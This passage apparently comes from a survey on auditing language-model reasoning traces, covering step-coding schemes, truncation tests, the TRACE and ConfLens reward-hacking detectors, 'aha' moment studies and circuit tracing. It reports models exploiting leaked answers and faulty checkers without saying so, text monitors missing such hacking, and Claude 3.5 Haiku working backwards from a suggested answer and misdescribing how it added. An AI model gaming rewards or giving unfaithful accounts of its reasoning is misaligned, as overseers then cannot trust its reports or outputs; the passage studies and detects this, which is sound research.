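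The two largest figures are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4o saw the correct answer before marking each trace. A hesitant trace that ends in a wrong answer has well-matched confidence, so a fair number of wrong answers should get that label. GPT-4o gave it to only 0.6% of them. Nyandwi and colleagues point out that the label was also rare (3.4%) on lucky guesses, meaning correct answers reached by bad reasoning, but GPT-4o itself decided which answers were lucky guesses.

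Labels that depend on visible wording are more reliable. When labeling expressions of doubt, GPT-4o agreed well with three other judge models (kappa of 0.71 to 0.79). Self-correction is also more useful than its modest lift suggests. Among traces in which GPT-4o found at least one error, those with a self-correction reached the right answer 39 percentage points more often than those without.

The figure for considering alternatives matters most for detecting brute force, because a model that searches in writing tries one possibility after another. Correct and incorrect traces contain this step about equally often, so accuracy can't be used to tell whether a model searched. The position of a step may be more informative than its presence. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) found that explicit checks just after reading the problem and just after giving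 an answer were associated with correct answers.

Nyandwi and colleagues' "shortcut" label, for traces that skip necessary steps, could easily mislead an auditor. A trace based on insight also skips steps, but unnecessary ones, and a judge has to understand the problem to tell the difference. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, models without reasoning training took shortcuts more often than reasoning models (34.2% of traces against 20.3%) and also scored higher (58.4% against 54.1%).

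### A coding scheme

Coders seem to agree more readily about individual steps than about a whole trace. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), two annotators classified the style of whole traces as formal, everyday, mixed or undetermined. Their agreement (kappa) was only 0.29 for a reasoning model and 0.15 for its non-reasoning counterpart, rising to 0.48 and 0.19 after relabelling. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) used models to label individual actions in programming traces, and human annotators who relabelled a sample largely agreed with the models (kappa of 0.816). The tasks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it favours coding the steps first and classifying the whole trace afterwards.

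The scheme below adapts Han and colleagues' division of solutions into creative and rudimentary steps, Beger and colleagues' test of whether a rule holds beyond the examples, and Nyandwi and colleagues' label for self-correction.

| Code | What the step does | What the coder also records |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | States something about the problem that makes many cases unnecessary | Which cases it removes, and whether it is true in general or only in the examples |
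| Case | Examines one or more candidates | How many, and out of how many |
| Routine | Calculates or rewrites something without choosing between cases | Any error |
| Gap | Gives a result without the work behind it | How many cases the trace leaves out |
| Source | Relies on a remembered answer, a known puzzle or a file | Where the information came from |
| Repair | Withdraws or corrects an earlier step | Which step |
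| Conclusion | Gives the answer | Which earlier steps the argument needs |

The coder labels the whole trace by what its conclusion depends on. The written method is insight if the conclusion depends on a true fact and the number of remaining cases doesn't grow with the problem. It is brute force if the conclusion depends on a list of cases that does grow. If the conclusion depends on a fact that holds only in the examples, that indicates an unintended rule. If it depends on a source, that indicates recall or a leaked answer. If it depends on a gap in the reasoning, the coder should mark the method as undetermined instead of guessing what the model left out.

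The table shows two invented traces on whether any square number below 10,000 ends in 7. Both reach the correct answer, which is no.

| Trace and line | Text | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | The last digit of a square depends only on the last digit of the number squared. | Fact | True in general; reduces 99 numbers to ten digits |
| A2 | The squares of 0 to 9 end in 0, 1, 4, 9, 6, 5, 6, 9, 4 and 1. | Case | Ten out of ten |
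| A3 | There is no 7 in that list, so the answer is no. | Conclusion | Needs A1 and A2 |
| B1 | 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36. No 7 at the end so far. | Case | Six out of 99 |
| B2 | 47, 64, 81, 100, 121. | Case | Five more, one of them wrong |
| B3 | Wait, 7 × 7 is 49, not 47. Still no. | Repair | Corrects B2 |
| B4 | Carrying on up to 9,801, none of them ends in 7. | Gap | Leaves out 88 squares |
| B5 | There's a beautiful symmetry in the last digits of squares, so the answer is no. | Conclusion | Needs B1 to B4; the symmetry does no work |

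Trace A is insight even though it lists cases, because the list would have ten entries however high the limit was. Trace B resembles brute force but shows only 11 of the 99 squares. The model may have checked the other 88 without writing them down, remembered that squares never end in 7, or guessed, so the coder should mark the trace as undetermined and note the visible search. Trace B never explains the symmetry in B5 or uses it to rule anything out, although B5 sounds more insightful than anything in trace A.

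Coders should label the traces before they see the correct answer, and record separately whether the answer is right and whether each step is valid, because a correct answer can come with invalid steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) measured how often this happens on generated arithmetic problems, where a program can check every step. The share of correct answers with an invalid trace was 0.5% on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23.

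### Where coding goes wrong

A judge model may label a step creative because of how the solution sounds or how much progress the step makes. Han and colleagues had both o3 and DeepSeek-R1 divide the same 28 human solutions into creative and rudimentary steps. Both found an average of 7.8 steps per solution, but o3 called 2.1 of them creative and R1 called 3.9. On one puzzle, R1 counted announcing the final answer as a creative step. An auditor could check whether wording affects the labels by giving the judge two versions of the same argument, one plain and one full of exclamations about elegance.

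Judges also tend to defer to whatever they are told is correct. Han and colleagues took 14 puzzles that o3 had got wrong and swapped the labels, presenting o3's flawed solution as the official one and the human solution as the model's own. When asked to find the errors in the human solution, models usually accepted that it was wrong, sometimes with absurd explanations. A judge that sees an answer marked as correct may therefore find faults in any trace that disagrees with it.

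Style can also come from training. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, models trained on the shortest solutions calculated only the quantities they needed in 99.9% of traces at 15 operations. For models trained on traces that worked out every quantity in the problem, the figure was 40%. An economical trace may therefore reflect the model's training examples rather than a discovery about the problem.

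A tidy final answer can hide a search, as the "direct check" in the dollar puzzle did. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) coded visible answers and hidden traces separately, on a task that models can do by spelling out a word letter by letter. With reasoning switched off, two Claude models did this visibly in 100% and 87% of answers, and two OpenAI models in 5.2% and 0.4%. With reasoning switched on, the OpenAI models did the spelling only in the trace, so a coder with only the final answers would have missed it. Auditors should code both texts where they can get them, and state which one each label describes.

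Many studies also lack a proper human baseline. o3 labelled 13.2% of the human solutions to the mathematics puzzles as brute force, and 13.0% of its own. But people post solutions on a puzzle website after they have finished, and may leave out the searching that led to them. A fairer comparison would code people thinking aloud as they solve the same puzzles. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) comes closer by coding human and model traces for the same 28 elements. Twelve of these, including breaking a problem into parts, were more common in correct traces than in incorrect ones for both groups. Logical coherence took up a larger share of correct traces than of incorrect ones in people, but a smaller share in models, so a sign of success in people may not be one in models.

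Many studies label only one run per problem, as Beger and colleagues did for their main results. If a model uses brute force on a puzzle in 30% of runs, a single run has a 70% chance of missing it. With ten runs, the chance falls to about 3%.

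## Cutting and restarting the reasoning to see what it contributed

A truncation test shows how much of a trace the model needed to reach its answer. The researcher cuts the trace at some point and makes the model answer from the part before the cut. If the model gives the same answer from the first tenth of a trace as from the whole, it didn't need the other nine tenths.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to a model with 175 billion weights that predates reasoning models. The model wrote 100 traces for each of many multiple-choice questions. The researchers split every trace into sentences, usually three to six, and made shortened copies with no sentences, the first sentence, the first two, and so on. They put each copy into the prompt in place of the original, asked for the most likely answer, and counted how often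 it matched the answer that followed the complete trace.

The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. Writing a trace raised the model's accuracy on AQuA from 28% to 43%, while on ARC Easy it got 96% right with or without one. On the logic questions in LogiQA, traces changed the answer more often than on any other set except AQuA, yet accuracy only rose from 42% to 43%, so a trace can determine the answer without making it more likely to be right.

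Lanham and colleagues also replaced the trace with a row of dots. Accuracy didn't rise, so the model wasn't using the extra computation for helpful unwritten calculation on these questions. In another test, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. *LIFT* (2025) uses cutting as a separate check on such edits, because an edited step may not fit the text around it, and the model may react to that mismatch rather than to the missing information.

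Reasoning that comes after the conclusion can still be faithful, as Lanham and colleagues point out. A model may see at once that the chessboard with missing corners has unequal numbers of black and white squares, and then explain this correctly.

### Turning the cuts into a score

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) uses truncation to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a loophole instead of by doing the task. The method, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation, where AUC means "area under the curve"), assumes that exploiting the loophole takes less work than doing the task. The length of the text doesn't show how much work the model did, since a model with a leaked answer can still write a page of algebra.

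The researchers cut the reasoning at set percentages of its length, add the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, and sample five answers at each cut. They estimate the expected reward at that point as the share of those answers that earn the reward. For programming tasks, they instead sample one program and use the share of tests it passes. They plot the expected reward against the percentage of the reasoning kept and calculate the area under the curve.

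Suppose a model gets the locker puzzle with 1,000 lockers, where the answer is 31. In one run the prompt contains the answer, and in the other the model has to simulate the students. The table gives made-up shares of correct answers.

| Share of the trace kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the prompt | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Simulation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

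The area is the sum of the averages of each pair of neighbouring values, multiplied by 0.2, the width of each strip. The first run's area is (0.8 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) × 0.2 = 0.96, and the second's is (0 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.7) × 0.2 = 0.22. TRACE flags a response if its area exceeds the model's average area before reinforcement learning, on the assumption that the model wasn't hacking then.

To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained small open models on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one set of mathematics problems, the correct answer appeared before each question and looked like a problem number. In another, the checking program also accepted any negative number. For programming tasks, they either put the solution in the prompt with an instruction not to use it, or rewarded any program containing the word "else".

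The models learned to use these loopholes without mentioning them. In one case, the number 0 appeared before a problem about a horse earning carrots on a chessboard. The model worked out an answer of 2 carrots, confirmed that this was possible, and then concluded that the answer was 0.

To find out which correct answers a model had copied, Wang and colleagues replaced the number in front of the problem with a wrong one. If the model then failed, they labelled its original response as hacking. This is stricter than removing the number, because a model that can solve the problem but copies when it can would still succeed without the number. Where the checking program was faulty, they marked the same answer again with a correct program.

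They compared TRACE with a monitor, a larger language model that read each question and response and classified the solution as genuine or not. They scored both by F1, which combines the share of hacking responses a detector catches with the share of its flagged responses that are actually hacking. A perfect detector scores 1. For a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to use leaked answers, TRACE scored close to 1.0 in mathematics, while a 72-billion-parameter monitor levelled off near 0.7. In programming, TRACE reached only about 0.6, but a 32-billion-parameter monitor stayed below 0.1.

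The negative-number loophole was particularly hard for the monitor to catch, because a model could solve the problem in the normal way and then add a minus sign. Cutting the trace exposed this, since the forced answers were already negative at early cuts. The monitor did better when the hint took some work to use, such as "3 × 3 + 3" instead of 12, because the model then had to write down part of the calculation.

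Wang and colleagues also tried to discover loopholes with TRACE. They sorted responses into two groups by score and asked a language model how the groups differed, and it correctly identified the leaked numbers. But they had already told the model in the prompt that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning, so this is weak evidence that the method would find a loophole nobody suspected.

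Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, retested TRACE, with GPT-4o as the monitor. They added a condition in which the prompt said a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain value. Nobody had trained the model to exploit such hints. Their own method, ConfLens, measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are when it has to begin its answer. It doesn't need the correct answer and took at most about a tenth as long as TRACE. The table gives F1 for a model with three billion weights.

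| Task and loophole | GPT-4o reading the trace | TRACE | ConfLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, professor's hint | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
| Maths, answer as problem number | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Maths, faulty checker | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Code, professor's hint | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.633 |
| Code, solution at start of prompt | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 |
| Code, faulty checker | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.796 |

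TRACE was much better than the text monitor when training had taught the model to use a loophole, but had almost no advantage with the professor's hint. Zhang and colleagues labelled responses by removing the hint rather than changing it. If a model copied an answer it could have worked out itself, they would therefore have counted its reasoning as faithful. Some of the detectors' apparent false alarms may therefore have been correct.

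### Comparing early answers with the model's own final answer

TRACE needs a way to reward answers, and many audits don't have one. In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reward with the model's final answer, whether or not it was correct. They cut the trace every 30 tokens, made the model answer five times at each cut, and calculated the share of answers that matched the final one. The latency is the fraction of the trace the model has written when this share first reaches 0.8, or four answers out of five.

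They gave a small model 50 school arithmetic problems, once normally and once with "Hint: the answer is" followed by the correct number. The median latency was 0.727 without the hint and 0.032 with it. They measured how well latency separated the two conditions using AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen normal trace has a longer latency than a randomly chosen trace with a hint. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC was 0.878 overall and 0.931 for the 40 problems the model got right both times, so latency wasn't just picking up wrong answers.

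Shen and colleagues had expected honest reasoning to show more backtracking, in which the model moves away from its eventual answer before returning to it. That measure was almost useless, with an AUROC of 0.520.

The hint stayed in the prompt while the researchers forced early answers. A model that has to answer immediately may repeat the hint even if it would have worked out the problem given time. A short latency shows that the answer was available early, but not that the model relied on the hint in its full attempt. To establish that, an auditor would need to rerun the full attempt with a wrong hint, as Wang and colleagues did. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend using latency to choose which traces to inspect, not as proof of hacking.

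### What an early answer can mean

The main difficulty with all these scores is that a real insight can also make the answer available early, as can recall, an unintended rule, or a problem easy enough for the network to solve without writing anything. An auditor can use the scores to detect hacking only when there is reason to rule out these other explanations. The table shows how to tell them apart using variations like those of the locker puzzle.

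| Why the answer may be available early | Further test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answer | Replace it with a distinctive wrong answer | The model gives the wrong answer |
| Recalled answer | Change one condition so that the answer changes, and keep most of the wording | The old answer, or a much later one |
| Unintended rule | Choose versions where the rule fails | An early but wrong answer |
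| Easy problem | Make new versions that need more steps | The right answer takes more and more tokens |
| Insight | Make larger versions, then one where the structural fact no longer holds | Early and right on the larger versions; later when the fact fails |

Because the cuts are measured as percentages of the trace, the area depends on how much the model writes after reaching the answer. Suppose a model writes a 200-token divisor argument and then writes another 1,800 tokens checking it. The right answer is available after 10% of the trace, so the area is at least 0.9, almost as high as with a leaked answer. If the model had stopped after the argument, the area would have been much lower, although the insight would have been the same. Wang and colleagues recognise that such overthinking can inflate their score, and suggest measuring the inflation on clean problems. An auditor should also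 record how many tokens the model had written when the right answer became available, and what it had just written. Correct answers that begin right after the sentence about divisors are better evidence of insight than any value of the area.

A late answer doesn't prove genuine reasoning either, especially if developers have trained the model on the test itself. In *CRoS* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for changing its answer when they cut its trace. Its traces shrank to an average of 350 tokens, compared with 1,890 for a model rewarded only for correct answers, and the share of informative steps fell from 52% to 41%. If a trace contains little useful information, the model has to guess more, and its guesses change wherever the researchers cut. The training improved the score without making the reasoning more useful, which also matters for anyone who wants to reward individual steps.

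### Changes of direction in a trace

Auditors truncate a reasoning trace to find the point where an answer becomes available. Some traces contain text that seems to mark that point. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described an "aha moment" in which a model it had trained by reinforcement learning wrote "Wait" partway through a problem and started to re-evaluate its approach.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, studied such shifts in over a million traces. They trained small Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning and tested them repeatedly during training, on competition mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles out of the way. GPT-4o marked a shift when a trace contained a cue such as "wait" and a real change of strategy. Its labels agreed well with the majority view of human annotators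 (kappa of 0.79).

Only 6.31% of traces contained a shift. The table shows how often shifts occurred in each model and how they related to accuracy.

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, maths | 2.65% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, maths | 1.50% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 5.04% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, crosswords | 1.22% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
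| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also give combined figures for the smallest model, 2.57% accuracy with a shift and 16.44% without. These are misleading, because about 83% of its shifts occurred in Rush Hour, which it almost never solved with or without one.

Hard problems may also cause both shifts and failures. When the researchers compared traces of the same problem, the smallest model's deficit in mathematics fell from 18.4 percentage points to 8.3, so more than half of the gap came from differences between problems. The remaining gap still counts against the idea that shifts are usually insights. In crosswords, the same comparison left an advantage of 3.3 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

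This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding of Nyandwi and colleagues that traces with a self-correction were more often right. They counted any corrected step, including a small slip in arithmetic, whereas d'Aliberti and Ribeiro counted changes of strategy. A model that abandons its whole approach is probably less likely to reach the right answer than one that corrects an arithmetic slip.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also define a stricter kind of "aha" moment. The model must have failed the problem at every earlier stage of training, with few shifts in its traces, and traces with a shift must now be more accurate than its traces overall. In the smallest model, between 0.45% and 2.80% of combinations of problem and training stage met this definition, depending on how much earlier success and shifting d'Aliberti and Ribeiro allowed. Each combination rests on only eight traces and any gain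 in accuracy counts, so some of these moments may be chance.

Telling a model to reconsider worked better than waiting for it to do so on its own. The researchers ran each problem a second time with an added instruction beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider." In mathematics, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right ones to wrong. Showing that the instruction itself caused the gain would require a comparison with a second attempt that used the same number of tokens without it.

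The method can't detect a change of approach that the model doesn't put into words, so it would miss any insights the model doesn't state. *AhaPro* (2026), a newer benchmark built on rebus puzzles, has the same limitation because it also looks for "aha" moments in the visible text.

### How much a single step matters

A trace can matter as a whole even if many of its steps do nothing. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured each step separately. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, forced the model to answer right after it, and recorded how much the probability of the model's original final answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, to test whether the step was necessary, and once with the numbers in the earlier steps also changed, to test whether the step could lead to the answer without their support. The True-Thinking Score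 is the average size of the two effects.

For example, suppose the original answer has a probability of 0.90 after the real step and 0.88 after the altered one. When the earlier steps are also altered, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.10. The score is the average of the two differences, (0.02 + 0.40)/2 = 0.21. Testing only with the earlier steps intact would make this step look almost useless, because those steps already contained enough information to reach the answer.

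Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On MATH, a collection of school-competition problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, were decorative, as were nearly 60% of those by the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. Some correct self-checks were also decorative. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers before a correct check, and the model gave a wrong answer despite the check.

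Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy after losing up to half of its reasoning steps, starting with those that scored lowest. Its accuracy fell quickly when the highest-scoring steps were deleted.

The score has two weaknesses as a test of insight. It measures a step's effect on an immediate answer, so a step that introduces a good approach may score close to zero because the model still has work to do. Later steps did score higher on average. The method also works by changing numbers, which suits calculations better than a sentence such as "opposite corners have the same colour." A low score is therefore good evidence that a late calculation or check did not contribute to the answer, but weaker evidence that an early idea did not.

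### Continuing compared with starting again

Another way to evaluate a partial trace is to let the model finish it. Researchers cut the trace at several points, sample a few continuations from each, and look for the point where the success rate jumps. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) argues that such jumps often have a trivial cause.

Suppose a solution takes 3,000 tokens, and each continuation may use up to 1,024. Continuations from token 1,000 reach the limit before finishing, while those from token 2,000 can finish. The success rate jumps somewhere between the two because the remaining work starts to fit within the limit, even if the model did only routine arithmetic throughout.

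Bulut separates this from real progress with a restart control, a fresh attempt that gets the same total number of tokens. If p(t) is the success rate of continuations from token t and R(C) is the success rate of fresh attempts with C tokens, then

advantage(t) = p(t) − R(t + 1,024).

If three of four continuations from token 1,024 succeed, the success rate p is 0.75. For a fair comparison, fresh attempts need 2,048 tokens, to account for the 1,024 used before the cut. If two of four fresh attempts succeed, the continuations have an advantage of 0.25. If three succeed, the first 1,024 tokens helped no more than the same number used on a new attempt.

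The study used two small open models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, and 89 problems from MATH, chosen because the models were likely to solve them some of the time. This gave 178 problem-model pairs, which Bulut calls cells. In each cell, the model wrote one trace of up to 16,384 tokens. Bulut cut the trace at points from 16 to 8,192 tokens and sampled four continuations from each point. Bulut also ran four fresh attempts at each of four budgets, from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens.

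A jump counted as a breakthrough only if at least three-quarters of continuations succeeded, the advantage was at least 0.5, and fewer than three-quarters of fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens succeeded. The table shows the results for the cells.

| Result | Gemma-4 | Ministral-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations already succeed from the first 16 tokens | 26 | 17 |
| A fresh attempt with 4,096 tokens also succeeds | 4 | 33 |
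| Continuations succeed, but without a large enough advantage | 3 | 2 |
| Continuations succeed only from the last cut | 0 | 8 |
| Continuations don't reliably succeed | 55 | 29 |
| Breakthrough | 1 | 0 |

Only one breakthrough survived, 896 tokens into one of Gemma's traces, with an advantage of 0.75. Two other cells had a large enough advantage, but fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens also solved those problems. In early tests, Ministral seemed to show clear breakthroughs partway through its traces. When Bulut raised the limit on continuations to 4,096 tokens, the model solved the same problems continuing from only the first 16 tokens.

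The partial traces did have some value, however. In 13 of Ministral's cells, continuations reached the required success rate only at the last cut. For nine of these, Bulut had restart results with exactly the same total number of tokens, and continuing beat restarting in all nine, with a median advantage of 0.31. The other four needed restarts of 9,216 tokens for an equal comparison, which Bulut hadn't run. Compared with restarts of 8,192 tokens, continuing did better in two cells and equally well in two.

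But fresh attempts usually caught up when given more tokens. With 8,192 tokens, they reached a success rate of three-quarters in 11 of the 13 cells and matched the continuations' rate in nine. Bulut concludes that a long partial trace mostly saves tokens and seldom makes an otherwise unreachable solution possible. The nine wins for continuing probably overstate how often it is better, because these 13 cells qualified by having successful continuations. A partial trace that heads in the wrong direction could easily be less useful than a fresh start.

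The restarts also show why each model fails. Among the newer problems that weren't solvable almost at once, Ministral solved 0% from scratch with 1,024 tokens and 79% with 8,192, while Gemma's share stayed at 10–12%. Ministral mainly needed more tokens, but Gemma lacked something that more tokens, at least up to 8,192, didn't supply. A rise like Ministral's could come from brute force or from any other long calculation.

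The restart control tests whether a trace reached something that fresh attempts rarely reach, which is narrower than testing whether the model had an insight. If a model notices the divisor argument every time it sees the locker puzzle, continuing the trace will have no advantage over restarting, because each restart will include the same insight.

The evidence comes from one author, who tested two small, compressed models on school-competition mathematics. Each cell has only one original trace, and success rates are estimated from four to eight attempts. With four attempts, a model that succeeds half the time has a 31% chance of getting at least three right. Equal numbers of tokens also don't guarantee equal computation. The claims about "aha" moments concerned much larger models trained by reinforcement learning, and Bulut says the next step is to test such a model. Breakthroughs may also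 be more common on research problems, where most fresh attempts fail, than on problems chosen because small models can sometimes solve them.

### Predictors that only recognise hard problems

Bulut raises a similar objection to claims that an attempt's success can be predicted from its first few tokens. Researchers have trained classifiers to predict success from a model's internal activations, and report AUROC values of 0.79 to 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. If the two attempts are at different problems, a classifier can rank them correctly just by recognising which problem is harder.

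A small example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model gets nine of ten attempts right on an easy problem and one of ten right on a hard problem. A predictor scores every attempt at the easy problem 0.9 and every attempt at the hard one 0.1, without using any information about how individual attempts are going.

The 10 successes and 10 failures make 100 success-failure pairs. The predictor ranks 81 correctly, because the success is on the easy problem and the failure on the hard one. It ranks one pair wrongly, because the problems are reversed. In the other 18, both attempts are at the same problem and have the same score, so each pair counts as half, adding 9. The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90.

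Bulut writes this as

AUROC<sub>pooled</sub> = λ × AUROC<sub>within</sub> + (1 − λ) × AUROC<sub>between</sub>,

where λ is the share of success–failure pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. In the example, λ is 0.18, the value within problems is 0.5 and the value between problems is 81/82, or about 0.988. This again gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90. If a study has only one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and even a very high AUROC can't show that the predictor learned anything about the attempt itself.

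The same effect appears in real data. Bulut scored each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions using only whether the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded, ignoring the trace itself. These scores had an AUROC of 0.873. Bulut then closely reconstructed a published classifier that uses activations after four tokens, on a dataset with 256 attempts at each of 128 problems. Its AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496 within them, measured on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare.

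Bulut trained a separate classifier for each of the 22 problems and found clear early signs of failure in three. In two of these, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without much reasoning. Bulut also ran a test on the two small models, with rules fixed in advance, and found that early signals gave no detectable gain over a prediction based on the question alone, though the uncertainty was wide enough that a moderate gain remains possible.

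The same confound can affect scores from truncation. If a model settles on an answer early for easy problems and late for hard ones, an auditor who compares traces of different problems may mistake easy problems for ones whose answers leaked. Shen and colleagues avoided this by running every problem with and without the hint. An auditor who can't remove a suspected leak should at least collect several attempts at each problem and compare attempts at the same problem.

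## Looking at the computation inside the model

An auditor who can see inside two systems may find that they work differently even when they give the same answer to every question. The clearest example comes from Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), who in *The Clock and the Pizza* trained small networks to add two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder on division by 59. There are only 3,481 possible questions, so the networks can be tested on all of them, and networks of different designs learned to answer them perfectly.

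Zhong and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned two procedures, which are easier to follow on a 12-hour clock face. Both first place the numbers 30° apart around a circle. To add 10 and 3, the "clock" procedure adds their angles, 300° and 90°. The total of 390° is a full turn plus 30°, which is the position of 1.

The "pizza" procedure takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is in the direction of 15°. Doubling that gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. For 6 and 7, the midpoint is on the opposite side, at 195°, but doubling gives 390°, which is the same position as 30°. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the pizza.

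The midpoint of 6 and 7 is 0.97 of the way from the centre to the edge, but the midpoint of 10 and 3 is only 0.26 of the way, which gives a weaker signal. For opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 or 3 and 9, the midpoint is the centre, so the procedure can't distinguish an answer of 8 from an answer of 12. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite. The networks also combine several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

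This weakness helps to tell the procedures apart. If a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer and w is the angle between consecutive numbers, the scores for c are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

Only the pizza score depends on how far apart a and b are. The pizza procedure averages the two numbers, so a small change to either has the same effect on the score, whereas the clock procedure multiplies them and the effects generally differ.

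| Measurement | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the effects of nudging each input | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Independence of the correct answer's score from the distance between inputs (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

Later researchers dispute how different the procedures are. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (*On the geometry and topology of representations*, 2025) re-analysed the original networks and found the pizza's disc of midpoints in the clock network too. They conclude that the clock procedure, as first described, doesn't occur naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both networks as approximating the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from several of its remainders. The measured differences remain, so the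 dispute is largely about whether the networks use two algorithms or two versions of one. An auditor looking for insight doesn't need to settle it, because under both descriptions the network uses the fact that the numbers wrap around in a circle.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling step by running every possible input, without working out how the network performs it. A language model has far too many possible inputs to check this way.

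### Probes, patching and circuit tracing

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in a readable form. However, the network may not use that information, and a powerful probe may be computing the answer itself. Researchers can check for this second possibility by training the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. The "logit lens", a related method that needs no training, applies the network's final output step to an earlier layer to show what the network would have output at that point.

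Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information in particular activations. The researcher runs the network on two prompts, copies some activations from one run into the other, and sees whether the answer changes. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues did this in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) with problems such as 226 − 68, taking the replacement activations from problems such as 21 + 17. If replacing one component's activations makes 158 less likely and 38 more likely, the answer depends on information in that component. The test doesn't show what the component calculates, and an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the component played no part, because other components may do the same calculation.

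Circuit tracing tries to map the intermediate steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. Individual neurons usually take part in many unrelated computations, so the researchers trained a replacement model that imitates the original using "features", which more often match a recognisable concept such as Texas. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how the features influenced one another. The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. They tested it by suppressing or adding features in Haiku itself.

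One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which helped produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento", so it used the intermediate step. But the graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Haiku was apparently reasoning in two steps and using a remembered association at the same time, so an auditor may have to attribute the answer to both.

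Circuit tracing can also expose the use of a leaked answer. One prompt asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and said that a person had got 4. Haiku wrote what looked like a calculation, but the graph showed that it had divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8 for the cosine. Changing the suggested answer changed the trace to match. On an easier problem involving the square root of 64, Haiku got 8 whatever answer the prompt suggested. An auditor could have run this last comparison without seeing inside the model.

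Lindsey and colleagues had a clear guess about what they would find in this example, so the example doesn't show that the method would detect a problem nobody suspected. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it couldn't show why Haiku attended to the suggested answer.

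### How language models add

The best-known result from the Haiku study is how the model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the answer, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". Another path worked out the last digit, using a stored fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

When asked how it got the answer, Haiku wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the sum again in that conversation and found the same two paths. Like the children in Siegler and Stern's experiment, Haiku described an ordinary procedure but used a different one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

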